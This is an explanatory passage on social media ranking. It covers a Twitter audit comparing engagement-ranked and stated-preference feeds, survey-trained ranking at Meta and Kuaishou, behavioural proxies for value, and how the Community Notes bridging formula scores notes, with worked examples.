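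Participants then rated the tweets from both timelines in a random order, without being told which timeline each came from. For each tweet, they rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad its author seemed, and how strongly it made them feel each of those emotions, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "extremely". If they considered the tweet political, they said how far left or right it leaned, whether its author was hostile to the opposing side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. Finally, they gave their stated preference by answering yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they would want to be shown tweets like this one.

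Twitter's ranking selected angrier tweets than the chronological timeline did, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD). The tweets were also more partisan (further from the political centre in either direction) and showed more out-group animosity (hostility from the author towards the other political side), each by 0.24 SD. After reading these tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD).

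The 0.47 SD rise in anger amounts to only about 0.19 of a point on a scale from 0 to 4, because a standard deviation here measures how much participants differed in the average rating of their chronological timelines, and they differed little. Tweet authors expressed at least slight anger in 18% of the chronological tweets and 26% of the ranked ones. Among political tweets, the figures were 52% and 62%. The pattern was much the same when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets instead.

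One of Milli and colleagues' five main hypotheses was that readers would feel happier and less angry on the ranked timeline, because companies keep the ranking changes that bring users back. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions, including happiness (0.12 SD). This result fits a ranking that selects for any strong reaction, pleasant or not.

Participants said they slightly preferred the ranked timeline overall, by 0.06 SD. They wanted 65% of its tweets and 63% of those in the chronological timeline, and rejected 13% in each. For political tweets alone, they preferred the chronological timeline by 0.18 SD, rejecting 16% of its political tweets and 22% of those in the ranked timeline.

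Participants wanted most of the tweets they saw, and even among the political tweets that the algorithm selected, they wanted 56%. The algorithm raised the share of wanted tweets by only two percentage points over sorting by time, although Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed.

Two features of the audit complicate the comparison. First, it tested the algorithm Twitter was running that month, which did not optimise purely for engagement. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked timelines and 151 times in the chronological ones, and during the study the news site Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost him, which Musk denied. Second, participants said whether they wanted to see a tweet after rating its anger and, if it was political, its hostility. The order was the same for both timelines, but it may have made people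 harsher on hostile tweets. Economists often trust behaviour over surveys partly because respondents may give the answer that seems to be expected of them.

### A feed built from users' own answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build the feed each participant would have had if stated preference decided the ranking. They pooled the tweets from a person's two timelines, scored each one 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This part of the study was exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it in advance.

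A variant of this ranking subtracted half a point from a tweet's score if the tweet was hostile to the other side. A hostile tweet that the user wanted therefore scored 0.5, above any tweet that the user felt indifferent about, so the penalty could only change the order of tweets with the same answer. The table gives the effect of all three rankings relative to the chronological timeline, in standard deviations (SD).

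| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's feeling toward the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Reader's feeling toward own side | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Stated preference, all tweets | 0.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

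The numbers in the last row are large because the researchers picked tweets by the same answers they used to score them. The other rows are more informative. Ranking by stated preference removed most of the anger, partisanship and hostility that Twitter's ranking had added, although the feed was still a little angrier than the chronological one. The stated-preference ranking did little to improve how people felt about their opponents. The effect was −0.10, against −0.17 under Twitter's ranking, and Milli and colleagues did not find a significant difference between the two.

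Participants tended to reject hostility towards their own side and accept it towards the other, so the stated-preference feed mainly removed attacks on the reader's own side. Among political tweets, 34% attacked the reader's opponents in Twitter's ranking, compared with 33% in the stated-preference feed. The fall in partisanship likewise came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the other side. Of all the feeds compared, the stated-preference feed had the highest share of political tweets from the reader's own side and the lowest share from opponents.

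Ranking by engagement can expose people to more of the other side, possibly because opponents provoke replies. For left-leaning participants, right-leaning tweets made up 8% of the political tweets in the chronological timeline and 16% in the engagement-ranked one. For right-leaning participants, the share of left-leaning tweets was 21% in both. Ranking by stated preference can remove the added exposure to the other side. Whether this is a loss depends on the tweets, because a steady supply of opponents' most irritating tweets is a poor way to learn what they think.

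Amanda Agan and colleagues found that engagement ranking on Facebook increased users' exposure to people of their own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues found the opposite pattern for political groups, and suggest that political loyalty may be partly a considered preference. If so, asking people to think harder about what they want won't remove it. That loyalty may be acceptable in an answer about what is worth reading, but it makes such answers a weak guide to which political claims a reader has reason to believe.

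The hostility penalty improved the feed without giving users less of what they had said they wanted. Attacks on the reader's opponents fell by about half, to 17% of political tweets, and the tilt towards the user's own side disappeared. Hostile tweets of any kind fell only from about 9% of the feed to about 5%, a drop of less than one tweet per ten-tweet timeline. The penalty worked because users' answers were too coarse to rank the tweets they wanted. Participants wanted nearly two-thirds of the tweets they rated, so a typical pool held about eleven wanted tweets for ten places, and some held many more. The designer had to break these ties. Choosing at random let through more hostility, while penalising hostility applied a value that the researchers, not the users, had chosen.

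### What the audit leaves open

No participant scrolled through the stated-preference feed. Milli and colleagues computed it from at most twenty tweets per person, about half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked, whereas a platform would choose from thousands. The preference for one's own side could be weaker in practice than it appears here, because users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained any. It could also be stronger, because a larger pool would let the system fill the whole feed with agreeable posts.

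The audit also recorded only how participants felt immediately after reading single tweets, which is weak evidence of lasting attitudes. When researchers switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed in 2020, they found no significant effect on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Neither study could measure how ranking changes what people write. If Twitter users had already learned to post what the algorithm promoted, the chronological timeline contained some of that material too, and the audit would understate the effect.

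The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Of the participants, 53% were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of the Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. All of the data come from one platform, Twitter (now X), which has since replaced its ranking system.

No direct replication of the audit seems to exist as of October 2026. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examines which accounts gained visibility on Twitter, but it reuses the audit's data, so it can't independently confirm the findings.

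The closest newer test is *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026). In September and October 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 American X users, matched to the national population on ethnicity, gender and party. They asked participants how important basic values such as tradition and caring for others were to them, and had a language model label the values each post expressed. They compared each person's priorities with the values in the posts using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). People's stated values correlated moderately with the values in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but slightly negatively with the values X's ranking boosted (−0.15).

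The mismatch was larger for Democrats (a correlation of −0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second, pre-registered study, it held up for Democrats (−0.20), but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04). These correlations are modest, and general values are different from wanting or not wanting a particular post. Still, the study supports the Twitter audit's broader conclusion that the ranking doesn't select what people endorse from among the accounts they follow, and it does so on a later version of the platform with a different measure of what users want.

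Epstein and colleagues also tracked what participants did over the next 24 hours. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their stated values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to object. If that explains the mismatch, much of the gap between engagement and stated values comes from the formula's heavy weighting of replies, and a platform could narrow it by cutting that weight, without surveying users. The evidence is thin, though, because the analysis rests on 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those actions, or about 65, were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the explanation still needs a causal test.

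In interviews for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults compared a news feed that maximised engagement with feeds they had put together themselves. The engagement feed contained more short posts, memes and screenshots, while the participants' own feeds contained longer text. One participant described the engagement feed as "more about shock value and entertainment". Another had liked a single conspiracy-theory post and then received a flood of similar ones. The like was sincere, but the participant didn't want more posts of that kind, and the platform couldn't tell this from the like.

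Milli and colleagues could only simulate the hostility penalty, but a live experiment has now tested a similar change. Northwestern University (2026) reported on a two-month comparison of an engagement feed, a chronological feed and a third feed that pushed down toxic posts and very frequent posters and favoured constructive dialogue. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants weekly about online dialogue, partisan animosity and their experience of the platform. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. As with the hostility penalty, researchers rather than users chose what to push down.

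## How do platforms rank on survey answers, and does it work?

Milli and colleagues could build a feed from survey answers because each participant had answered for every tweet in the pool. A platform has to rank billions of posts for people who mostly never answer a survey. It asks a few of them, trains a model to predict what everyone else would say, and ranks on the predictions. Meta, YouTube and the Chinese video company Kuaishou all work this way. Meta and Kuaishou report that ranking this way made users slightly more satisfied and slightly more active. These results come from the companies' own tests, and because satisfaction and use rose together, they don't show what either company would do if the two conflicted.

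### From a sampled question to a score

The method has four steps.

1. The platform picks a small random share of views and shows a one-question survey with them, such as "Was this video worth your time?"
2. Engineers train a model on the answers. Its inputs describe the viewer, the post and the viewer's past behaviour, and its output is the probability that this viewer would answer favourably about this post.
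3. The ranking formula multiplies that probability by a weight and adds the result to the terms for replies, likes and so on.
4. The company gives the new formula to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else on survey answers, engagement and retention (whether people keep coming back).

In the invented example from the opening section, post A scored 1.05 and post B scored 0.30, because A was more likely to draw a reply. Suppose the model also predicts a 0.2 chance that the user would say A was worth their time and a 0.7 chance for B, and the platform gives this prediction a weight of 2.

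- Post A: 1.05 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.45
- Post B: 0.30 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.70

B now ranks first, and any weight above 1.5 would have been enough to put it there.

The reversal depends on the model predicting clearly different answers for the two posts. A poorly trained model predicts close to the average answer for every post. If it predicted 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, A would stay ahead at the same weight, by 1.85 to 1.30, and the platform would need a weight above 7.5 to change the order. Weak predictions are common. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Several others said that a model's accuracy varied by subject, such as between cats and politics, so they might have to collect extra answers where it did badly.

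YouTube described its version of the first two steps in 2021. It asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. A model trained on these ratings predicts everyone else's, and YouTube keeps some ratings out of the training to check the predictions.

Surveying users at random has an advantage over waiting for them to volunteer an opinion, because it also asks people who watch without giving feedback. On most platforms at the workshop, only a few percent of users ever used a ranking control other than the follow button.

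### What the companies report

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predicted survey answers. Several said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that other models did not. They said the result depended on how the question was worded and whether retention was measured in views or visits. In a 2024 paper, a version of which later appeared in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this point. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys as recommendation signals "far from pervasive."

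There is better evidence that adding predicted survey answers to ranking can improve what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, although Facebook had not asked users whether the posts were true. People's opinion of the platform as a whole is much harder to change. When Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. Ranking experiments have typically changed broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

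Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey-trained model for Facebook's short-video feed. Each day the company asks a random share of viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. Engineers reduce the answers to favourable or unfavourable and train a small model on them. The table compares the model's predictions with those of the rules Meta previously used to guess people's interests.

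| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of users' actual matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the answers were favourable. Someone who guessed "no match" every time would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rules. The new model is a real improvement. Its figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 with users' answers, though it only had to predict two categories.

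Reels now gives videos with high predictions a modest boost and demotes those with low ones. Meta says that in a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4%, low ratings fell 6.84%, total engagement rose 5.2%, and violations of its content rules fell 0.34%. Ratings should improve when a feed optimises for the survey question. The rise in engagement is more informative, because it suggests that the old rules were missing videos people were glad to watch. Meta also claims that retention improved but gives no figure.

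Kuaishou's engineers had far fewer answers to work with. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". The survey appears on about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those surveys, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

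If engineers train a model on a few survey answers and a vast number of clicks at once, the clicks outweigh the answers. Li and colleagues give the answers their own small set of adjustable parameters, which the click data can't alter. They then train the main ranking model to rank videos that people called satisfying higher, using direct preference optimisation, a technique from training language models on people's preferences between responses. In a seven-day test on two parts of a short-video platform, the satisfaction measure rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, watch time by 0.56% and 0.46%, and the company's seven-day retention measure by about 0.04% on both.

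YouTube and Pinterest have disclosed less. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said in a September 2026 interview that the company aims for long-term value, which it judges by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered. Surveys help it separate time spent from satisfaction. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* notes that the interview, which a YouTube employee conducted on a YouTube channel, included no supporting data. In its overview of non-engagement signals, as quoted by Social Media Today, Pinterest warns that engagement ranking can surface what its chief executive calls the "car crash we can't look away from." This explains why a company would want other signals, but it doesn't show how well they work.

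### What an answer is evidence of

Asking people makes sense only if they know something about themselves that their records don't show. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) offers some support, as it reports that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. The study used MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender at the University of Minnesota, where members guessed how they would rate particular films. Researchers could compare these guesses and the site's own predictions with the ratings that members entered later. Films are a favourable case because people choose them deliberately and later rate mainly the ones they decided to watch. Viewers have much less to go on when predicting whether they will like a stranger's 20-second clip.

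A platform also ranks almost entirely on predicted answers, which are weaker evidence than real ones. In the invented example used earlier to explain likelihood ratios, people gave a favourable answer about 60% of the videos they had good reason to watch and 15% of the others, a ratio of 4. Meta's published figures imply that its model predicts a favourable answer for about 66% of the videos that users would rate favourably and about 25% of those they wouldn't. If the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the user's reasons, then

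- with good reason to watch: 0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.25 ≈ 0.50
- without good reason: 0.15 × 0.66 + 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 0.31

The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.6, not far above the example's 1.25 for finishing the video. Half the inputs to this calculation are invented, but the ratio would fall with other inputs too, because each imperfect step between a person's reasons and the ranking formula weakens the evidence.

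Relying on predicted answers also limits how far a survey term can adapt to one person, such as the driving instructor who collects road-rage clips for his lessons. The same limit probably applies to Meta's Reels model, because Meta feeds it the main system's predictions of what the user will do, along with features describing behaviour, content and interests.

Only an unrepresentative minority of users answer the surveys. Meta weights responses to correct for groups that answer less often. Weighting works for traits the company can see, such as age or how much someone uses the app, but it can't account for people being too absorbed or too irritated at that moment to answer. Kuaishou shows its survey only after seven seconds or half the video, so it never asks people who swipe away sooner, although a quick swipe is itself informative.

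People may also give answers that flatter them. Saying a documentary was worth your time makes you look serious, even if only to yourself. Survey designers sometimes avoid this by asking indirectly. Workshop participants often got significantly different answers when they asked users whether a post made them angry than when they asked whether it would anger other people. The indirect wording spares people an embarrassing admission, but it's less useful as evidence of their own reasons because it asks about other readers.

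Many survey questions are vague or too easy to say yes to. Several platforms found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because almost anything a person has just watched can seem worth the time. YouTube once tried to spread out the answers by offering "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Meta's question about interests can miss regret. Ruth, the viewer who watches road-rage clips until one in the morning and regrets it, could truthfully answer that they match her interests very well.

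A company can also choose a question because it gives a convenient answer. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms can try out wordings until an innocuous question supports a demotion that would otherwise be controversial. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, the ranking followed the company's judgement about misinformation, and users' answers made it easier to defend. The demotion may still have been right, but the survey would be weak evidence that users wanted it.

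The timing of a survey also affects what it measures. Kuaishou asks viewers about their immediate experience of the current video, which Li and colleagues deliberately separate from long-term interests and values. An answer given within seconds will partly reflect the mood the viewer was already in. As evidence that the answers are valid, they report that people who answered "satisfied" watched and interacted with that video more than usual, and people who answered "dissatisfied" did so less. This rules out random tapping, but it judges answers by whether they agree with behaviour, when the reason for running a survey is to learn where the two disagree. A later paper on the same data, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), goes further and uses the answers as approximate "ground truth" for satisfaction.

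Even honest, careful answers about single posts may reveal little about whether a person's time on the app was well spent. Suppose Ruth watches 120 clips of 30 seconds each. She could sincerely say that each one was worth half a minute and still think the hour was a mistake, because she lost sleep, though no single clip kept her up for long. The engineer who wrote YouTube's 2021 account admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube's remedy was to ask people to rate each video, but a star rating doesn't measure what the viewer could have done instead.

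Some platforms use session-level surveys, which ask people at the start of a visit about their previous one. Ruth could then answer the next day, after she has felt the ill effects. One platform at the workshop considered such surveys a useful middle ground between questions about single posts and questions about life in general. However, if Ruth says that last night was a waste, the system still has to work out which of the 120 clips were responsible. Trials that vary the mix of clips could help, but would need many more answers than platforms now collect.

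### Recovering value from behaviour

Because survey answers are scarce, some researchers have tried to infer what people value from behaviour that platforms already record. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats value as a hidden variable that everything a user does reflects, more or less reliably. The method uses one explicit signal as an anchor, which means the designer is willing to assume how that signal relates to value. It then interprets the other behaviours by how they occur together with the anchor.

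The simplest version needs only a little algebra. Take as the anchor a button marked "see fewer posts like this", and make two assumptions. People press it only on posts that they don't value, and when they don't value a post, they are equally likely to press it whatever else they did with the post. If c is the share of unvalued posts on which people press the button, then for any behaviour, such as liking or replying,

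share of those posts that the user didn't value = (press rate after that behaviour) / c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that c is 2% and that people press the button on 0.2% of the posts they like and 1.2% of the posts they reply to. Then users didn't value 10% of the posts they liked and 60% of the posts they replied to. Even without knowing c, a platform could conclude that a replied-to post is six times as likely as a liked one to be unwanted. It could then justify cutting the weight on replies without relying on an engineer's hunch.

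Milli and colleagues ran their full model on Twitter data from millions of users. They judged qualitatively whether the result captured a sensible notion of value, and stress that the designer must decide what to value before measuring it. Leaked Facebook research suggests that buttons of this kind help show what users value. Facebook trained a model of dislikes on clicks of the small "X" that hides a post. When it added the model to the ranking, "worth your time" answers rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content became 8 to 10% less common.

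Either assumption can fail. Some people report or block posts so that other users see less of them, so a partisan might press the button on an opponent's post that was worth reading. The opposite problem arises with Ruth. If people absorbed in a clip rarely stop to press anything, the press rate after finished clips will be low even when viewers regret them, and the model will predict that she values what she finishes.

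Another approach uses data on when people return to the platform, rather than what they do with each post. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the two selves described earlier. They assume that content that appeals only to the impulsive self brings people back for a short while, whereas useful content has a lasting effect on how often they visit. Given enough data on the timing of visits, a model can separate the short-lived effect from the lasting one and rank content on the lasting one.

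Suppose that a cliffhanger raises the chance of a visit tomorrow by five percentage points but has no effect by next week, while a cooking lesson raises it by two points tomorrow and still by one and a half next week. Ranking on next-day returns would favour the cliffhanger, even though the lesson has the more lasting effect. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a related model, in which a person's rate of use rises when the value of what they have just seen exceeds a natural rate of decay, and falls when it doesn't. Because this alone would imply that good recommendations make use grow forever, the model also assumes that interest runs down during long sessions. This gives even a company that wants engagement a reason to suggest a break.

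Both of these, like the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, assume that people don't keep coming back to things they would rather do without. Habit is the obvious exception. Ruth has opened the app every night for months, so her return visits would look like the lasting effect that is supposed to indicate value. A method based on returns could protect people from content they tire of after a week, but not from a routine they regret and keep up.

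### When retention decides which answers count

Meta researchers have combined the two approaches by asking people whether they will come back. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that asked viewers how likely they were to return to the app "to view more posts like this". Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers collected about 64,000 answers to this question across 18 countries. They also collected 76,000 answers to "Was this video worth your time?" and 59,000 to the question about matching interests. They then tested how much the answers to each question improved a model that predicted whether the person would watch videos on the platform the next day.

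| Information given to the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict answers to that question and added the predictions to the ranking formula. The formula boosts a video when the predicted probability of a favourable answer is above 0.76 and demotes it when the probability is below 0.38. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.03% (±0.026). Reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and uses of the "not interested" button by 2.6%.

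The paper presents this as a way of aligning the feed with what users say they want, and the drop in complaints suggests that some users did get a better feed. But users are forecasting a visit, which they can do accurately without approving of the feed. If Ruth answered at midnight, she would say "very likely" and be right, and so would the driving instructor. Asking "was this worth your time?" could distinguish the two of them, at least if they were asked the next morning, but the answers wouldn't help predict tomorrow's visit.

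This doesn't show that Meta has given up on the other questions. Across content categories, a person's average answers on returning and on worth correlated at 0.63, so a feed that ranks on one will often do well on the other. And although the interests question failed to predict who came back the next day, Meta says that ranking on it raised retention on Reels. Both can be true because a single answer may barely help predict whether someone opens the app tomorrow, while a feed that improves slightly on every view may bring more people back over time. A question that fails the prediction test could therefore still improve retention in a live experiment.

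A company that launches a survey term only if it raises retention fails the concern test, because each term is in the formula for its effect on retention. The best defence is that people have other things to do, so if they return to an app for years, it is probably giving them something they value. This is plausible for many users, but least so for those with strong habits or few alternatives, who were the reason for using surveys.

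According to *Ranking by Engagement*, company leaders would accept a substantial short-term fall in daily users if they were confident it would lead to more daily users later. A company that does this is investing in future retention. It would show concern for its users only if it kept a survey term in its ranking after learning that some of the lost visits would never come back.

The effect of a retention filter is hard to see from outside the company. Suppose a company tests four survey terms, each of which makes users equally more likely to say the next morning that their time was well spent. Two raise visits by 0.05% and two lower them by 0.05%. The company launches the two that raise visits and announces, truthfully, that satisfaction and retention have both gone up. Its users are better off than before, but they never get the two changes that would have helped them use the app less,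 which are the ones Ruth needed most.

Companies sometimes override their engagement data. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to boost political posts. YouTube says that it doesn't want to recommend flat-earth videos even to people who report being very satisfied with them, though it adds that "responsibility is good for business." Both decisions concern political or false content, where outside pressure on the companies is strongest, and neither involves users' own judgments of whether their time was well spent. Among the survey-trained changes for which Meta and Kuaishou have published results, the companies kept none that made people visit less.

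## How does a bridging algorithm score approval across groups?

Bridging-based ranking looks for approval from people who usually disagree, whereas survey ranking predicts what one user would say about a post. The best-known example of bridging, the algorithm behind Community Notes, needs no information about anyone's politics. It infers from past ratings who tends to disagree with whom, then scores each note on the approval that remains after accounting for the raters' viewpoints.

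### Where the idea came from

Some websites rewarded cross-party approval before the practice had a name. YourView, an Australian site that ran before the 2013 federal election, gave participants a credibility score based mainly on support from people who disagreed with them. Another project ranked Twitter users by how well their tweets did with both Democrats and Republicans.

Ovadya's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022) proposes applying the practice to whole platforms. He argues that a ranking system distributes rewards, because people can convert attention into money, power and status. He compares engagement ranking to a centrifuge, because conflict holds attention and the feed then rewards more conflict. To counter this, he asks readers to imagine Facebook rewarding posts that lead to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on divisive subjects. He wants such a rule to be the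 default, and points to Birdwatch, the pilot that Twitter later renamed Community Notes, as an early working example.

In 2023 Ovadya and Thorburn extended bridging beyond social media. They treat ranking as the allocation of limited attention, since a feed slot given to one post is lost to every other. A facilitator makes the same kind of choice when deciding who speaks next in a citizens' assembly, and it also arises in ordering comments on a consultation website. Ovadya and Thorburn define bridging as aiming to "increase mutual understanding and trust across divides", which leaves room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation and does not require people to end up in the middle. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) adopts this definition for work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

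On this definition, a system is bridging to the extent that it increases understanding and trust. Nobody can observe that increase when choosing the next post, so designers use signals that they expect to go with it. Any bridging score is therefore a proxy, just as a click is. A puppy video can win approval from every political camp without increasing understanding between them. If left and right share a prejudice against a minority, a post expressing it might also get a high bridging score.

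Some critics reject the goal of bridging groups, as well as the signals used to rank content. They argue that destructive conflict sometimes drives social change, or that certain groups don't deserve bridging. A platform that adopts bridging-based ranking takes a position on both arguments without settling them.

### Three ways to compute bridging

The most common signal is diverse approval, which counts approval from people on different sides of a divide rather than total approval. Party loyalty is enough to explain why a Democrat would praise a note that embarrasses a Republican, but not why another Republican would. The Republican's praise is more likely due to something about the note, such as a good source or a fair tone. A system that uses diverse approval has to know who usually disagrees with whom. It can ask people for their party or infer their positions from their past ratings.

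Polis, an open-source consultation tool that Taiwan has used for digital policy, highlights statements that win agreement across opinion clusters. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. The software records these votes as +1, −1 and 0, places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, and divides the map into two to five clusters. A simple way to score agreement across clusters would be to multiply their approval rates. With two clusters of equal size, a statement with 100% approval in one and 30% in the other scores 0.30, while a statement with 60% in each scores 0.36 and ranks higher, although fewer people support it overall.

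Clusters are easy to explain to participants, but someone has to decide how many there are, and a person near a boundary counts entirely as a member of one group. Community Notes avoids both problems by placing raters along a continuous line.

The remaining approach judges the text of a post instead of people's reactions to it. A machine-learning classifier might estimate how contemptuous a post is, or whether it dehumanises a group, and the ranking formula would then lower its position. The hostility penalty that Milli and colleagues simulated on Twitter is similar, although readers did most of the labelling. A classifier can score a post before anyone has seen it, and nobody can sway it by organising votes. But its designers have to decide what counts as contempt, and a model that recognises contempt in English may miss it in Turkish, whereas approval patterns carry over between languages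 more easily.

Scoring by cross-party approval and scoring with a classifier can give different results for the same item. Both parties might approve of a blunt correction of a politician's false claim while a classifier rates it as hostile. A courteous essay that only one party likes would score well with the classifier but poorly on cross-party approval.

### The Community Notes formula

Contributors to Community Notes rate each other's notes as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), users need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record to join. X says a note appears on a post if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

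An early version of Birdwatch simply published any note that 84% of its raters found helpful. A group that turned up in numbers could meet that bar by itself. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced it with matrix factorisation, a method that explains a table of ratings by giving each rater and each item a few hidden numbers. The table has a row for each rater and a column for each note, and most of its cells are empty. Each filled cell holds 1 for "helpful", 0 for "not helpful" and, in the later version, 0.5 for "somewhat helpful". The model predicts each cell as

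predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

- μ is the global mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater intercept, which reflects how lenient rater u is compared with other raters.
- iₙ is the note intercept, the helpfulness of note n that remains after the other terms have done their work.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the rater factor and the note factor, which place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both lie on the same side of zero, and negative when they lie on opposite sides.

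The rater intercept corrects for people who rate most notes helpful. Suppose the global intercept μ is 0.2 and a "helpful" vote counts as 1. A "helpful" vote from a rater with an intercept of 0 leaves 0.8 to attribute to the note's intercept and factor. The same vote from a rater with an intercept of 0.3 leaves only 0.5.

Film recommenders use nearly the same formula, but they rank a film higher when the product of the factors is large, because that means the film is close to the viewer's taste. Community Notes uses the product to estimate how much of a note's approval comes from a shared viewpoint, and scores the note mainly on its intercept, which is the same for every reader.

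### How the model finds the two sides

The model starts with intercepts at or near zero and small random factors. It then adjusts all the numbers, over and over, to make the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The squared errors are smallest when the numbers reproduce the ratings. The other two terms penalise large numbers. This is called regularisation, and it prevents a model from fitting a few data points too closely.

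The two sides emerge from this adjustment without any information about party or followers. Suppose Ana and Ben rate twenty notes the same way, and Cleo rates every one the opposite way. Intercepts can't reproduce that pattern, because raising a note's intercept raises the predicted rating for all three people. The model can reproduce it with factors by placing Ana and Ben on one side of zero and Cleo on the other. When thousands of raters split along similar lines, the model spreads them along the line that best accounts for the splits, and chance determines which end is negative.

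In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 was "currently rated helpful" and appeared on the post. A note at −0.08 or below was "currently rated not helpful", and notes in between needed more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) runs the core model from X's open-source code with the same thresholds and penalties. X has since added a requirement that the note factor be between −0.5 and 0.5, so a note that strongly divides raters can't appear even if its intercept is high.

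### Two notes with six votes out of eight

A small example shows why notes with equal vote counts can get different results. The global mean is 0.2, every rater has an intercept of 0 and a factor of either −0.5 or +0.5, and the penalties are left out for now. Two notes each get six "helpful" and two "not helpful" votes.

The one-sided note gets all six "helpful" votes from raters at −0.5, and both "not helpful" votes from raters at +0.5. Writing i for its intercept and f for its factor, the model can match the ratings exactly if

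0.2 + i − 0.5f = 1 (raters at −0.5)

0.2 + i + 0.5f = 0 (raters at +0.5)

Adding the two equations gives 0.4 + 2i = 1, so i = 0.30, and it follows that f = −1.

The balanced note gets three "helpful" votes out of four on each side. The average rating is 0.75 for both groups, so it does not vary with viewpoint and the factor is 0. Solving 0.2 + i = 0.75 gives an intercept of 0.55.

| | One-sided note | Balanced note |
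|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" votes from raters at −0.5 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| "Helpful" votes from raters at +0.5 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Note intercept | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Note factor | −1 | 0 |
| Outcome | not shown | shown |

With raters at these two positions, the intercept is always the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.2, and the factor is the difference between those rates. The number of raters on each side affects neither value, so 600 more "helpful" votes from raters at −0.5 would leave the one-sided note's intercept at 0.30. When one side has few raters, each of them therefore has a lot of influence, which coordinated groups can exploit.

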